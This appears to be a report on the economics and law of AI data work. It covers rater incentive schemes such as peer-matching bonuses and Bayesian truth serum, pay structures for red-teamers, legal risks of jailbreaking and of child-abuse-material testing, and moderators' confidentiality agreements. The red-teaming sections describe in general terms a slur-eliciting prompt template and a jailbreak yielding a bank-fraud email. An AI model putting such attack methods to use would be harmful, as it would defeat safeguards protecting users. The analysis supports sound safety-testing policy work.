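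Workers describe a mix of these checks. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited the 160 people in their union-backed survey through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Only 14 per cent said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. Thirty-one per cent had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those went unpaid during the suspension.

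A rater at Telus described weekly quality-control tasks. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97 per cent accuracy, measured against documents that didn't cover many of the answers workers had to rate. At that standard, a rater who honestly disagrees with the reviewer on four items in a hundred fails without making a mistake. A former Outlier worker said the projects were "subjective but they like to say it is objective". The worker was a business expert whose work a reviewer who wasn't one had marked down. Managers advised raising the average by doing more good work rather than relying on an appeal.

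Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, told the researchers that platforms say they explain so little to keep out scammers. A cheat who could recognise the test items would indeed answer only those carefully. But honest raters who don't know the standard have to guess it, and the conventional answer is usually the safest guess.

Time limits can also leave raters unpaid for the time they need to form an opinion. One Telus worker said that a video could last three hours but the pay covered only five minutes. Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic, told More Perfect Union in an interview that raters who didn't know something were supposed to ask Gemini, Google's own chatbot, instead of researching it. Their ratings of Google's model could then rely on that model's own answers.

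AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 contractors of Outlier and its competitors. An American teacher with a PhD had spent two hours reworking a document when the software flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but couldn't work out the other, and risked being paid nothing when time ran out. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, reports that Chinese platforms often pay only after checking the work against a preset standard, while American ones generally pay when workers submit it.

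These accounts show how much can depend on a check. They don't show how often people change an honest answer to pass one.

### When it pays to agree

*Introducing the Cognitive-Biases-in-Crowdsourcing Checklist* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) advises designers of labelling tasks to ask first whether workers have a financial or social reason to judge some items differently from others. In its example, workers judge whether products are relevant to a search for a paella pan and get a bonus for each relevant one. Paying raters to agree with one another gives them such a reason whenever they expect to be in the minority.

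Suppose a rater thinks a chatbot's answer is harmful but expects 70 per cent of other raters to call it harmless. The vendor pays a ten-cent bonus for matching one randomly chosen peer. An honest vote earns the bonus 30 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 70 per cent, so a rater who votes honestly loses four cents on average. If the rater has to match the majority of five peers instead, an honest vote earns the bonus only 16 per cent of the time. Comparing each rater with more people therefore strengthens the incentive to conform, even though it sounds more rigorous.

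If everyone answered honestly, two randomly chosen raters would agree 58 per cent of the time. If the whole 30 per cent minority conforms, they always agree, which looks to the vendor like an improvement in quality.

The hidden view can even be the majority view. If 60 per cent of raters privately find the answer harmful, but every rater expects the others to call it harmless, they will all vote "harmless" and collect the bonus, and nobody will be able to discover the mistake.

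### Paying for surprisingly common answers

The economist Drazen Prelec published a reply to this problem in 2004, which he called Bayesian truth serum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among the older methods that show how payments can draw out honest opinions when nobody can check the answer. Raters give their own answer and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then scores the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share:

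score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

If 30 per cent of raters call the chatbot's answer harmful and the average prediction was 20 per cent, everyone who said "harmful" scores ln(0.30/0.20) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405. Everyone who said "harmless" scores ln(0.70/0.80) ≈ −0.134, because 70 per cent chose it and the average prediction was 80 per cent. The rater who had a reason to conform under the matching rule now scores 0.539 points more by voting honestly.

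The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, even if they aren't rare. It relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A rater who finds a response harmful will expect more people to agree than a rater who finds it harmless would, and will therefore expect the average prediction for "harmful" to be too low. Raters who find it harmless reason the same way about "harmless", so each side expects its honest answer to score best. A separate part of the score penalises inaccurate predictions. A rater who predicted 20 per cent when the true figure was 30 would lose about 0.03 points.

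This argument requires many raters who start from the same background beliefs and differ only in their own opinions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses a related method to score AI models, calls the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that a large and diverse pool can make up for the lack of shared beliefs, but a vendor with six specialists on a project doesn't have such a pool.

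Methods of this type also usually assume that raters care about their average score, with each point worth the same whatever their total, as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. That assumption fails if raters need to stay above a cut-off. Suppose honest answers earn 16 points in half of all weeks and 4 in the others, an average of 10, while conventional answers earn 8 every week. If the platform suspends anyone who scores below 7 in a week, the honest rater will probably lose access within a couple of weeks, despite the higher average. The paper proposes a scheme for questions with two possible answers in which honesty gives the best chance of clearing any cut-off.

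The most serious difficulty is that the scoring rewards honesty only if the other raters are honest too. If 29 of the 30 people in the minority hide their view, and the average prediction stays at 20 per cent, the one honest rater scores ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3. Fear of exposure could lead raters to hide their views like this.

The method also doesn't stop the employer from seeing the answer. For the rater in the earlier example who feared losing a $400 project, an honest vote had an expected cost of 40 cents. At ten cents a point, the honest vote gains them only about five cents. The vendor would have to pay about 74 cents a point to offset the expected loss. To pay raters by score, it would also need to know which answers were theirs, unless it paid through anonymous codes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also cites research in which making honesty the best strategy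 somewhat reduced the quality of the final model.

### Do raters have a view to hide?

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many raters have no settled opinion to conceal. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training with a reward model described earlier. The paper distinguishes genuine preferences, which stay much the same over time and across different wordings, from constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Some answers reflect no preference, because the rater had to click something, and others reflect a misunderstanding of the task.

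In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people scored from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello." Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to having no preference, 14 to constructed preferences, and one to a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled.

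These proportions are weak evidence about moral judgments, because only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, while 18 were greetings or similar small talk. The researchers also sorted the cases themselves and assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. Because they selected the cases for inconsistency, the sample can't be used to estimate how many answers in general reflect no real preference.

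In PluriHarms, a second dataset that is closer to safety work, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

The more consistent half of the raters also judged prompts to be more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They read this as evidence that inconsistent answers make the data too permissive. But part of the pattern may arise because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and removing any group of raters will flip some close votes. In either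 case, a vendor that pays for consistency or drops inconsistent raters removes noise but may also select stricter judges.

A bonus for matching others gives raters without an opinion a reason to guess the popular answer, and their guesses look the same as sincere votes. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend a penalty-free "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, concrete criteria, and pay that doesn't punish slow, careful work. They also suggest repeating at least 5 per cent of items, which would add $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000.

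According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google's raters used to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

If pay is by the item, raters could choose "unsure" for every item to avoid the work. A vendor that reacts by limiting its use brings the penalty back. Paying by the hour and checking effort on clear test items would be safer. People may also use "unsure" to hide a view, as when 20 of the 60 supporters of duty skipped the question and the remaining votes split 40–40. But if the vendor records the 20 "unsure" answers next to that split, the developer at least knows that something about the question is putting people off.

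### When agreement is the job

Developers have a good reply to much of this when they hire raters to apply a written safety policy rather than give their own views. If the policy permits a slur when a news report quotes it, a rater who marks the report as harmful has made a mistake, even if the rater sincerely believes it is harmful. A rater who sets aside a personal view to apply the policy is doing the job well. Because the policy determines the correct answers to test items, paying for accuracy is reasonable.

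*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends specific guidelines and a label for each rule in cases where being harmless conflicts with being helpful. It suggests calibration tasks and regular audits for labels that drift over time. Labels for each rule also help show why a rater disagrees. A rater who says that the news report breaks the rule on slurs has misread the rule, while one who says that it breaks no rule but is still harmful may have found a gap in the policy.

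This reply holds only where the policy gives an answer. Where the GlobalLogic worker's documents gave no guidance, 97 per cent accuracy could only mean agreement with whoever checked the work. The reply also doesn't apply to the comparisons that train a reward model, if the developer wants to know which answer people actually prefer.

A vendor could ask raters separately whether an answer breaks the policy and whether they personally find it harmful. It could pay for accuracy on the first question and pay the same for any answer to the second. In the earlier example, the policy label might be a unanimous "harmless", while answers to the second question would still show that 30 per cent disagreed. This would work only if raters believed that their second answer didn't count against them.

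### Paying people to break a model

Red-teamers don't have to match anyone, but the way they earn money affects which attacks they try.

| Pay | What earns the most | What the developer may miss | Effect on the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per hour | Staying at work | Attacks that a harder-working tester would have found | Can abandon an upsetting conversation without losing money |
| Per attempt | Quick variations on one prompt | Attacks that need thought or many steps | Has to hurry, but can choose milder subjects |
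| Per successful attack | Methods that already work | New ideas, and attempts that failed | Loses everything by stopping early |

Anthropic's early project used two of these schemes. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, while Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group, starting with a given letter. Twenty groups and 26 letters make 520 such prompts, enough for 104 sets of five, or at least $780 at the Mechanical Turk rate. The researchers attribute this reuse to the incentive to finish more tasks in less time. That is plausible, but only 17 of the 324 red-teamers came from Upwork, too few for a good comparison with hourly pay.

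Paying only for success discourages this sort of padding but gives workers a stronger reason to repeat known attacks. The former Outlier worker had two hours to make a model misbehave, and earned nothing if it didn't. Suppose success pays $40, a familiar trick works nine times in ten, and a new idea works one time in five. The trick earns $36 on average and the new idea $8. The developer probably knows about the familiar trick already, but a new idea would have to pay $180 per success to be worth as much to the worker.

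Payment by results can also steer testers towards worse material. In Anthropic's project, requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language. Current models may have different weak points from those 2022 models, but testers paid by results will go wherever the weak points are. Anthropic encouraged testers to choose subjects within their own tolerance for risk, but that advice is harder to follow when those subjects don't pay. A tester who stops early also loses the whole fee, as crowdworkers do when they quit a task partway.

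Pay per successful attack also falls as the model improves. Anthropic's red-teamers rated about 35 per cent of their attacks as successful and could complete at least ten conversations an hour. At $5 per success, ten conversations would earn them $17.50. If a safer model reduced the success rate to 5 per cent, the same work would earn $2.50, and testers would leave just when the remaining faults had become hard to find.

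Paying testers for successful attacks also requires someone to judge which attacks succeeded. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers score 1,000 of the attacks, agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker (measured by kappa) was only 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 for a yes or no. Some attacks asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and the researchers weren't sure the workers had the expertise to judge the replies. A tester paid this way would therefore have a reason to choose attacks that look obviously harmful to a reviewer over subtle ones that might be more dangerous.

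Paying testers by the hour, with a modest bonus for faults nobody has reported before, would avoid most of these problems. Testers would also record failed attempts, so the developer could tell which attacks had failed and which nobody had tried. The bonus would have to be small enough that testers could still afford to stop.

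## What legal risks do red-teamers and raters run?

A tester can break a contract, and occasionally the law, while finding a fault. Their legal risk depends mostly on who gave them permission. Suppose three people send a chatbot the same "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, and the chatbot writes an email in which a fraudster poses as a bank. One works for the developer, one is a contractor with the developer's written permission, and one is an independent researcher with an ordinary paid account.

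| Risk | Employee | Contractor with permission | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the account | Very low | Low, if the developer has cleared the account | Considerable |
| Breach of the terms of service | Very low | Low within the agreed limits | High, since the terms usually forbid jailbreaks |
| US anti-hacking law | Very low | Low within the agreed limits | Unclear |
| US ban on breaking copyright locks | Very low | Low within the agreed limits | Low for prompts, higher for breaking encryption |
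| Criminal law on the output | Depends on the output | Depends on the output | Depends on the output |

A researcher's most likely problem is an account ban. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviews the policies of seven AI companies and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, most often Midjourney. An artist who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds and blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

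A company could also sue for breach of its terms or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US law that allows lawsuits and prosecutions against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database. A researcher who types a forbidden prompt into a valid account seems to be in a similar position, but the court left open whether a contract can set the limits of authorized access. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is more exposed, because the company has plainly withdrawn its permission. OpenAI made a similar accusation when the New York Times sued it over copyright, arguing that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

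Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and researchers worried that a model's safeguards might count as a lock. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered a petition to exempt AI research. The government refused the exemption, partly because the Office thought researchers didn't need one. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Office thinks that using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and evading limits on how fast a user can send requests do not by themselves violate section 1201. A court could still disagree. Breaking encryption for research that isn't about security is probably still illegal, and the next round of exemptions isn't due until 2027.

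Generating the fraudulent email is not a crime if nobody sends it. But some output is illegal to create or keep, and the developer's permission doesn't protect any of the three in those cases.

The model's owner also has to give permission. The contractors who tested rival chatbots in Meta's Cannes project didn't have that permission, so their position was much like the independent researcher's, except that they hadn't chosen the project.

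Raters run much less risk than red-teamers because they normally judge output inside a system that the client provides. The main exception is a rater or moderator who receives illegal images to review. US law gives platforms and their staff limited immunity when they report and preserve such images, but the immunity doesn't cover someone who gets a model to generate them.

### Two promises and a set of duties

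Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two promises to independent researchers. The legal promise is not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's published rules. The company would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

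This promise would not stop an automated system from closing the researcher's account, so the company would also make a technical promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for such research. The company would not restrict a project because the results might embarrass it. Researchers could apply for access through an independent review, appeal against a suspension, and get their accounts back if the company had made a mistake.

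In return, researchers would test only systems the rules cover and report faults promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would be illegal. They must not disrupt the service or destroy data. A researcher who accidentally finds another person's private data must stop, report it and delete all copies.

The proposal depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed either company had to trust it to be fair. Longpre and colleagues want a standard that researchers could later defend in court.

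Longpre and colleagues answer the objection that fraudsters would call themselves researchers by making protection depend on what a person did, so somebody who used the fraudulent email would get none. This works well for lawsuits, which happen afterwards, but less well for account bans. A company has to decide quickly whether to cut off somebody who is asking for dangerous material, and at that moment a careful researcher and a criminal may look the same. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance.

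### What companies and governments have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although the limits remained ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) repeated the paper's finding that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. Their terms still didn't allow outsiders to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to look for threats to national security.

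In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security testers, published a standard promise called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action, grant researchers limited exemptions from its terms, and support them if others make claims against them (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidelines add that an organisation should not decide alone what counts as good faith and cannot withdraw protection retroactively. These points address Longpre and colleagues' main complaint.

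However, the framework is voluntary. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for traditional security research by default in new programmes, but clients have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting it doesn't change which systems a programme covers, so a company could adopt it and still leave out its newest model. HackerOne names Anthropic as a client, but that doesn't show that Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor.

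The promise also binds only the company that makes it, and only for AI systems it owns or controls. It would not have covered the Cannes testers unless the three target companies had adopted it too. A person whose private data turned up in a test could still sue, and a prosecutor could still bring charges.

Since 2022, US Department of Justice policy has been that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. This helps a researcher who tries to steal data through a chatbot, but less clearly one who tests for racist answers, since the policy concerns security flaws. The department can change the policy, which does not bind state prosecutors or private companies. After the Copyright Office's decision, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wrote that the department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws.

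### When the test itself may be a crime

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the hardest case because making or possessing it can itself be a crime, whereas for most other harmful output the crime lies in how someone uses it. A tester who gets a model to generate such an image, even just to show that it can, may therefore be committing a crime.

In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography that involved no real children. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that Congress replaced it with a narrower law, which covers computer-generated images if they are legally obscene. Pfefferkorn (2024) writes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that the Constitution protects some AI-generated images as speech but not others, such as faked pornographic images of teenage girls. This makes it hard to test a model without legal risk, because testers can't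 be sure which kind of image it will produce until it has produced it.

British law is stricter than US law and bans creating, possessing or distributing child abuse images, even if AI made them. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines how the two countries differ.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* announced a study by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, and her colleagues, which found that legal risk was holding back this kind of testing at mainstream AI companies. The study drew on 52 interviews between mid-2024 and early 2025, but the interviewees also included teachers, police, legislators and victims, so only some of them could speak about testing. The study is evidence that companies fear prosecution, but it doesn't show that anyone has prosecuted a good-faith tester.

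David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, said Thorn would do more red-teaming if the law were clearer. He told Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that they hold back because "there's so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky. Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are authorized to store and review the material, which slows their work. Lawyers at a general AI company are unlikely to be less cautious than these specialists in child protection.

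Anthropic told Mithani that in-house experts red-team its models for child sexual exploitation, but didn't explain how. A company can lawfully check much of a model's behaviour without making an image, for example by testing whether a chatbot refuses to advise a groomer. Cleaning the training data doesn't replace tests of the finished model. In preliminary research that Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University described to Mithani, researchers filtered out about 94 per cent of a model's training images of a concept such as children, and the model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses.

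Developers also face risk if they don't test. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) argues that providing a generative model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to criminal liability for what users make with it, and that targeted precautions can reduce this risk. A company might therefore break the law by testing a model, or increase its risk of liability by releasing it untested.

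### What the United States has done

Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their laws on possessing CSAM, but Mithani points out that these exemptions don't protect testers from stricter federal law. A tester who follows Arkansas's rules could still face federal charges for the same image.

In September 2025, no federal law protected companies or researchers who wanted to run such tests. Pfefferkorn recommends a short, narrow act of Congress. The Department of Justice could publish a letter promising not to prosecute, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive orders on AI within days of taking office. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn thinks there are too many developers for this to work.

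Pfefferkorn repeated her case in the New York Times after the early 2026 scandal over sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that the law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. She called for immediate hearings and a safe harbor, according to Newser.

In April 2026 OpenAI was still asking the federal government for "clear protections" for red-teaming that involves images. The request appears in *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), which also proposes that states create a safe harbor for good-faith work against child exploitation, including safety research and red-teaming. The safe harbor would not shield negligent or reckless conduct.

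The same document recommends that states make it clearly illegal to attempt to generate CSAM, even if the model refuses. Offenders shouldn't escape liability because a safeguard worked, but OpenAI also wants such laws to support action against people who repeatedly test safeguards, which is a red-teamer's job. A state that adopted this recommendation without the safe harbor would increase testers' legal risk, since even a refused prompt could be evidence of an attempt. The safe harbor also seems to be written for "providers", so an independent researcher might face the new liability without the protection.

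A tester without permission would also be easy to find. OpenAI recommends that companies' reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children include the prompt and, where available, the suspect's account, email address and phone number. Such a report could lead to a police visit, a more serious consequence than the embarrassment a row in a spreadsheet might cause its author.

### Authorized testers in Britain

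Britain has chosen to approve testers in advance. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets the government create a legal defence for testers the Home Secretary has authorized. The Home Office's November 2025 *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for such material or faced significant legal risk. This gives Pfefferkorn's finding some support, since the government had no obvious reason to exaggerate companies' difficulties.

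Under the scheme described in the memorandum, ministers would name who may test and set conditions, which they could change. They could also suspend or withdraw an authorization and charge fees to recover their costs. A tester who breaks the conditions could commit a new offence, punishable by a fine. The defence would cover tests for CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) explains that it would also cover tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming.

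The Act's defence protects no one until ministers have written regulations, Parliament has approved them, and ministers have authorized particular testers. By July 2026 only part of the Act was in force, according to *Crime and Policing Act*, a guide for police by the law firm DWF.

Since 29 June 2026, under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a company is also guilty of an offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their authority. An executive who committed a crime by running an unauthorized test could therefore make the company guilty too.

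### The case against broad immunity

The most practical objection to a broad safe harbor for CSAM tests is that offenders would use it. Somebody caught with illegal images could claim to have been testing a model, and a prosecutor would have to disprove it. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. But a red-teamer hired through a vendor and a staffing firm may have no contract with the developer. If lawmakers applied that limit literally, it would protect the developer's own engineers but exclude the contractors who do much of the work. It would also exclude independent researchers, who have the most freedom to publish unfavorable findings about a model.

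A leaked test image can also harm real children, whatever the tester's motive. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet notes that AI-generated abuse images often show real children, including existing victims. Longpre and colleagues' approach, in which a court can judge the researcher's conduct afterwards, is therefore a poor fit here. It makes more sense to check the tester, the computer and the plan for deleting the images before the test begins.

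Pfefferkorn has also heard a political objection in Congress, that making tests legally safer for AI companies would help "Big Tech" when it deserves punishment. This argument is weaker, because a law can protect testing and still punish a company that releases a model that failed. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, wants the government to make testing compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Compulsory testing would answer the objection better than refusing protection, since companies would be required to test as well as protected when they do.

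The British model seems right for illegal images, provided that ministers put it into effect and that each authorization clearly covers the contractors who run the tests. It would be excessive for tests that try to elicit a fraudulent email or a racist joke, because requiring a minister's approval for every jailbreak would stop most independent research. The promises that Longpre and colleagues propose would be enough for those tests.

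### Faults that nobody looks for

Legal risk affects which faults testers look for. Longpre and colleagues report from discussions with other researchers that people may choose milder attacks over more offensive or dangerous ones, and text over images, because they are unsure how companies will react. Many wait until someone else has tried a type of test without trouble, then copy it. Some share sensitive findings only with close contacts. These are impressions rather than measurements, and they may understate the problem because the discussions left out people whom the risk had deterred from the field entirely.

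The risk also affects which models people test. In 2024 much of the independent research was on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could run them on their own computers, where no company could close their accounts. A model whose owner bans testers quickly may therefore have fewer published faults than a safer model that anyone can download.

Suppose a model fails 2 per cent of the time on two kinds of attack, one about bank fraud and one so risky that lawyers allow only 20 attempts. Testers make 5,000 attempts at fraud and find about 100 failures. There is about a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) that the 20 attempts of the other kind find none. In that case, a table of reported faults would show about 100 for fraud and none for the more serious harm, although the model is equally weak on both.

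The zero would be less misleading if the developer also published the number of attempts. At the 95 per cent confidence level, zero failures in 20 attempts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent, and zero in 5,000 with a rate of up to about 0.06 per cent. If the developer made no attempts, the zero gives no information about the model. Developers should therefore report how many tests of each kind they ran and which ones they avoided for legal reasons.

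Neither a bigger bonus nor more testers will fill this gap if all the testers get the same legal advice.

### Protection in exchange for a name

Permission usually requires testers to identify themselves. A developer can't exempt an account from suspension without knowing which account it is, and a minister can't authorize an unknown person. The permission creates a record that links the tester to attacks they may not want under their name, and it may come with a confidentiality agreement. So even though authorization removes the fear of prosecution or a ban, it can make testers more likely to avoid a test because they fear what colleagues or future employers would think.

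The legal promise in a safe harbor requires less disclosure from researchers than the technical one. HackerOne's guidelines recommend that protection apply by default to good-faith research, including work done before the researcher submits a report. A researcher could in principle stay anonymous and come forward only if a company threatened to sue. They would then have to prove that they wrote the prompts and followed the rules, so they would need to keep private records from the start.

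Researchers can get account protection without giving the developer their names. Under Longpre and colleagues' proposal, a university or nonprofit could approve researchers and give them access through its own account with the developer. The developer could trace misuse to the institution, which would be responsible for it, but wouldn't need to know which researcher sent each prompt. The institution could still reveal a researcher's name if the developer or a court demanded it.

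Authorities are unlikely to accept even that much anonymity for CSAM testing. They need to know who made each image, where it is and whether the tester has deleted it, because otherwise they couldn't tell an authorized tester from an offender claiming to be one.

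## Whom do confidentiality agreements protect?

Testers who give their names in exchange for permission to test often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) too. An NDA normally protects only the company's information, by barring workers from telling outsiders about the client, the guidelines or the material. Companies call this confidentiality, but the word can also mean protecting a worker's identity, so that nobody can connect that person with a label or an attack.

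### A contract that kept one side's secrets

Kauna Malgwi, who is based in Nigeria, moderated Facebook content for Sama and signed an NDA. She later used European data protection law to request her personal data from both Sama and Meta. Sama sent some payslips and part of the NDA, but didn't tell her that it had shared her data with Meta. She learned this from Meta's reply, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The NDA bound Malgwi to silence but didn't stop Sama from sharing her data. Sama may have had a good reason to share it, since Meta needs to know who uses its systems.

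*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), which Malgwi also co-wrote, used such requests to obtain two of Sama's NDAs. Both are labelled "mutual". Under them, information about employees and anything related to the company's operations is confidential, so moderators risk a breach if they reveal their own hours or targets. The duty lasts for five years after they leave, and Sama can ask a court to order them to stop talking and to pay compensation. Sama gave neither moderator a copy at hiring. One of them first received a version without clauses 4 to 11.

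Two contracts from one company, both for moderators, can't show what is typical. But 30 former Sama workers who sued in August 2026, some of whom had trained AI, filed an exit form that also imposes five years of silence. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) refers to two of them only as MAE and DHM. The two are hiding their names while asking the court to declare Sama's NDA void.

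### What companies have reason to hide

Pendse and colleagues note that companies encourage or require red-teamers to keep the faults they find confidential for security reasons. A jailbreak that still works could help a fraudster, so secrecy makes sense until the developer has fixed the fault. Some details, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, remain dangerous after the fix.

Protecting users' privacy is another good reason for confidentiality agreements. Workers at Sama who labelled video from Meta's smart glasses saw people undressing, and those people have a strong interest in the workers not revealing who they are. The agreements also protect trade secrets. Leaked guidelines would show competitors how a developer wants its model to behave, and a leaked answer key would let careless raters pass the test items.

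Secrecy can also protect workers. The Verge reported in 2019 that Facebook moderators at the outsourcing firm Cognizant had to hide who their client was, partly so that angry users couldn't find them. That precaution is sensible, but it couldn't have prevented Facebook's own software from leaking moderators' profiles.

None of these reasons requires secrecy about wages, the length of a shift, or the fact that a job involves reading about child abuse.

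### Talking to family or a therapist

The moderators at Cognizant also told The Verge that they felt pressure not to discuss the job's emotional toll, even with people close to them, and that this left them more isolated. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which moderators who got little recognition and couldn't speak publicly about the work began to wonder whether being able to do it meant something was wrong with them. A red-teamer who has spent the day writing as a groomer may find that doubt harder to dismiss without hearing someone else's view.

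Sama's definition of confidential information is broad enough to cover a conversation with a therapist. A court might well refuse to enforce the agreement against a worker for having one, but workers without a copy can't check what it says.

This evidence doesn't show how much harm NDAs do. Gauthier and colleagues found a link between silence and symptoms, but it could arise because illness makes people withdraw, and some moderators stay silent to spare their families. Nobody has compared similar workers with and without an NDA. Ending the secrecy also wouldn't be enough to get people treated, since only 23 per cent of the American data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had health insurance from their employer.

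### Comparing conditions

The documents that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained show what workers could learn from one another. One Teleperformance moderator's monthly salary was 30,000 Kenyan shillings, while two moderators at Sama got 60,000, including an allowance. Workers could receive up to 20 per cent of their salary as a bonus for meeting targets that the contracts didn't state. One Sama worker received a performance rating of zero and a pay rise in the same review. Another had a contract renewed for one week.

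A worker who has seen only one confidentiality agreement can't tell whether its terms are normal. In the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that data workers should be able to organise without fear of breaching restrictive NDAs, but their survey doesn't show how many workers have stayed silent because of one.

NDAs don't silence everyone. TBIJ's *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (2025) describes work in which reporters spoke to about 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries. Workers who talk to reporters may differ from those who don't, for example because they have already left their jobs or have less to lose.

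### Reporting a bad guideline

A mistaken guideline can do more damage than a careless rater, because everyone who follows it makes the same mistake. Raters are often the first to notice the problem. But 87 per cent of respondents to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for, which suggests that their complaints weren't leading to better instructions. Tighanimine and colleagues cite research in which outsourcing firms gave quality analysts' opinions more weight than moderators', even when the moderators knew more about the subject.

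Fear of losing work may do more than an NDA to keep raters from telling a supervisor about a concern, since an NDA usually doesn't forbid that. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents workers suing Scale AI, alleges that the company was more likely to terminate people who raised concerns about conditions, pay or processes. An NDA becomes important when the supervisor does nothing, because it stops the rater from taking the concern elsewhere.

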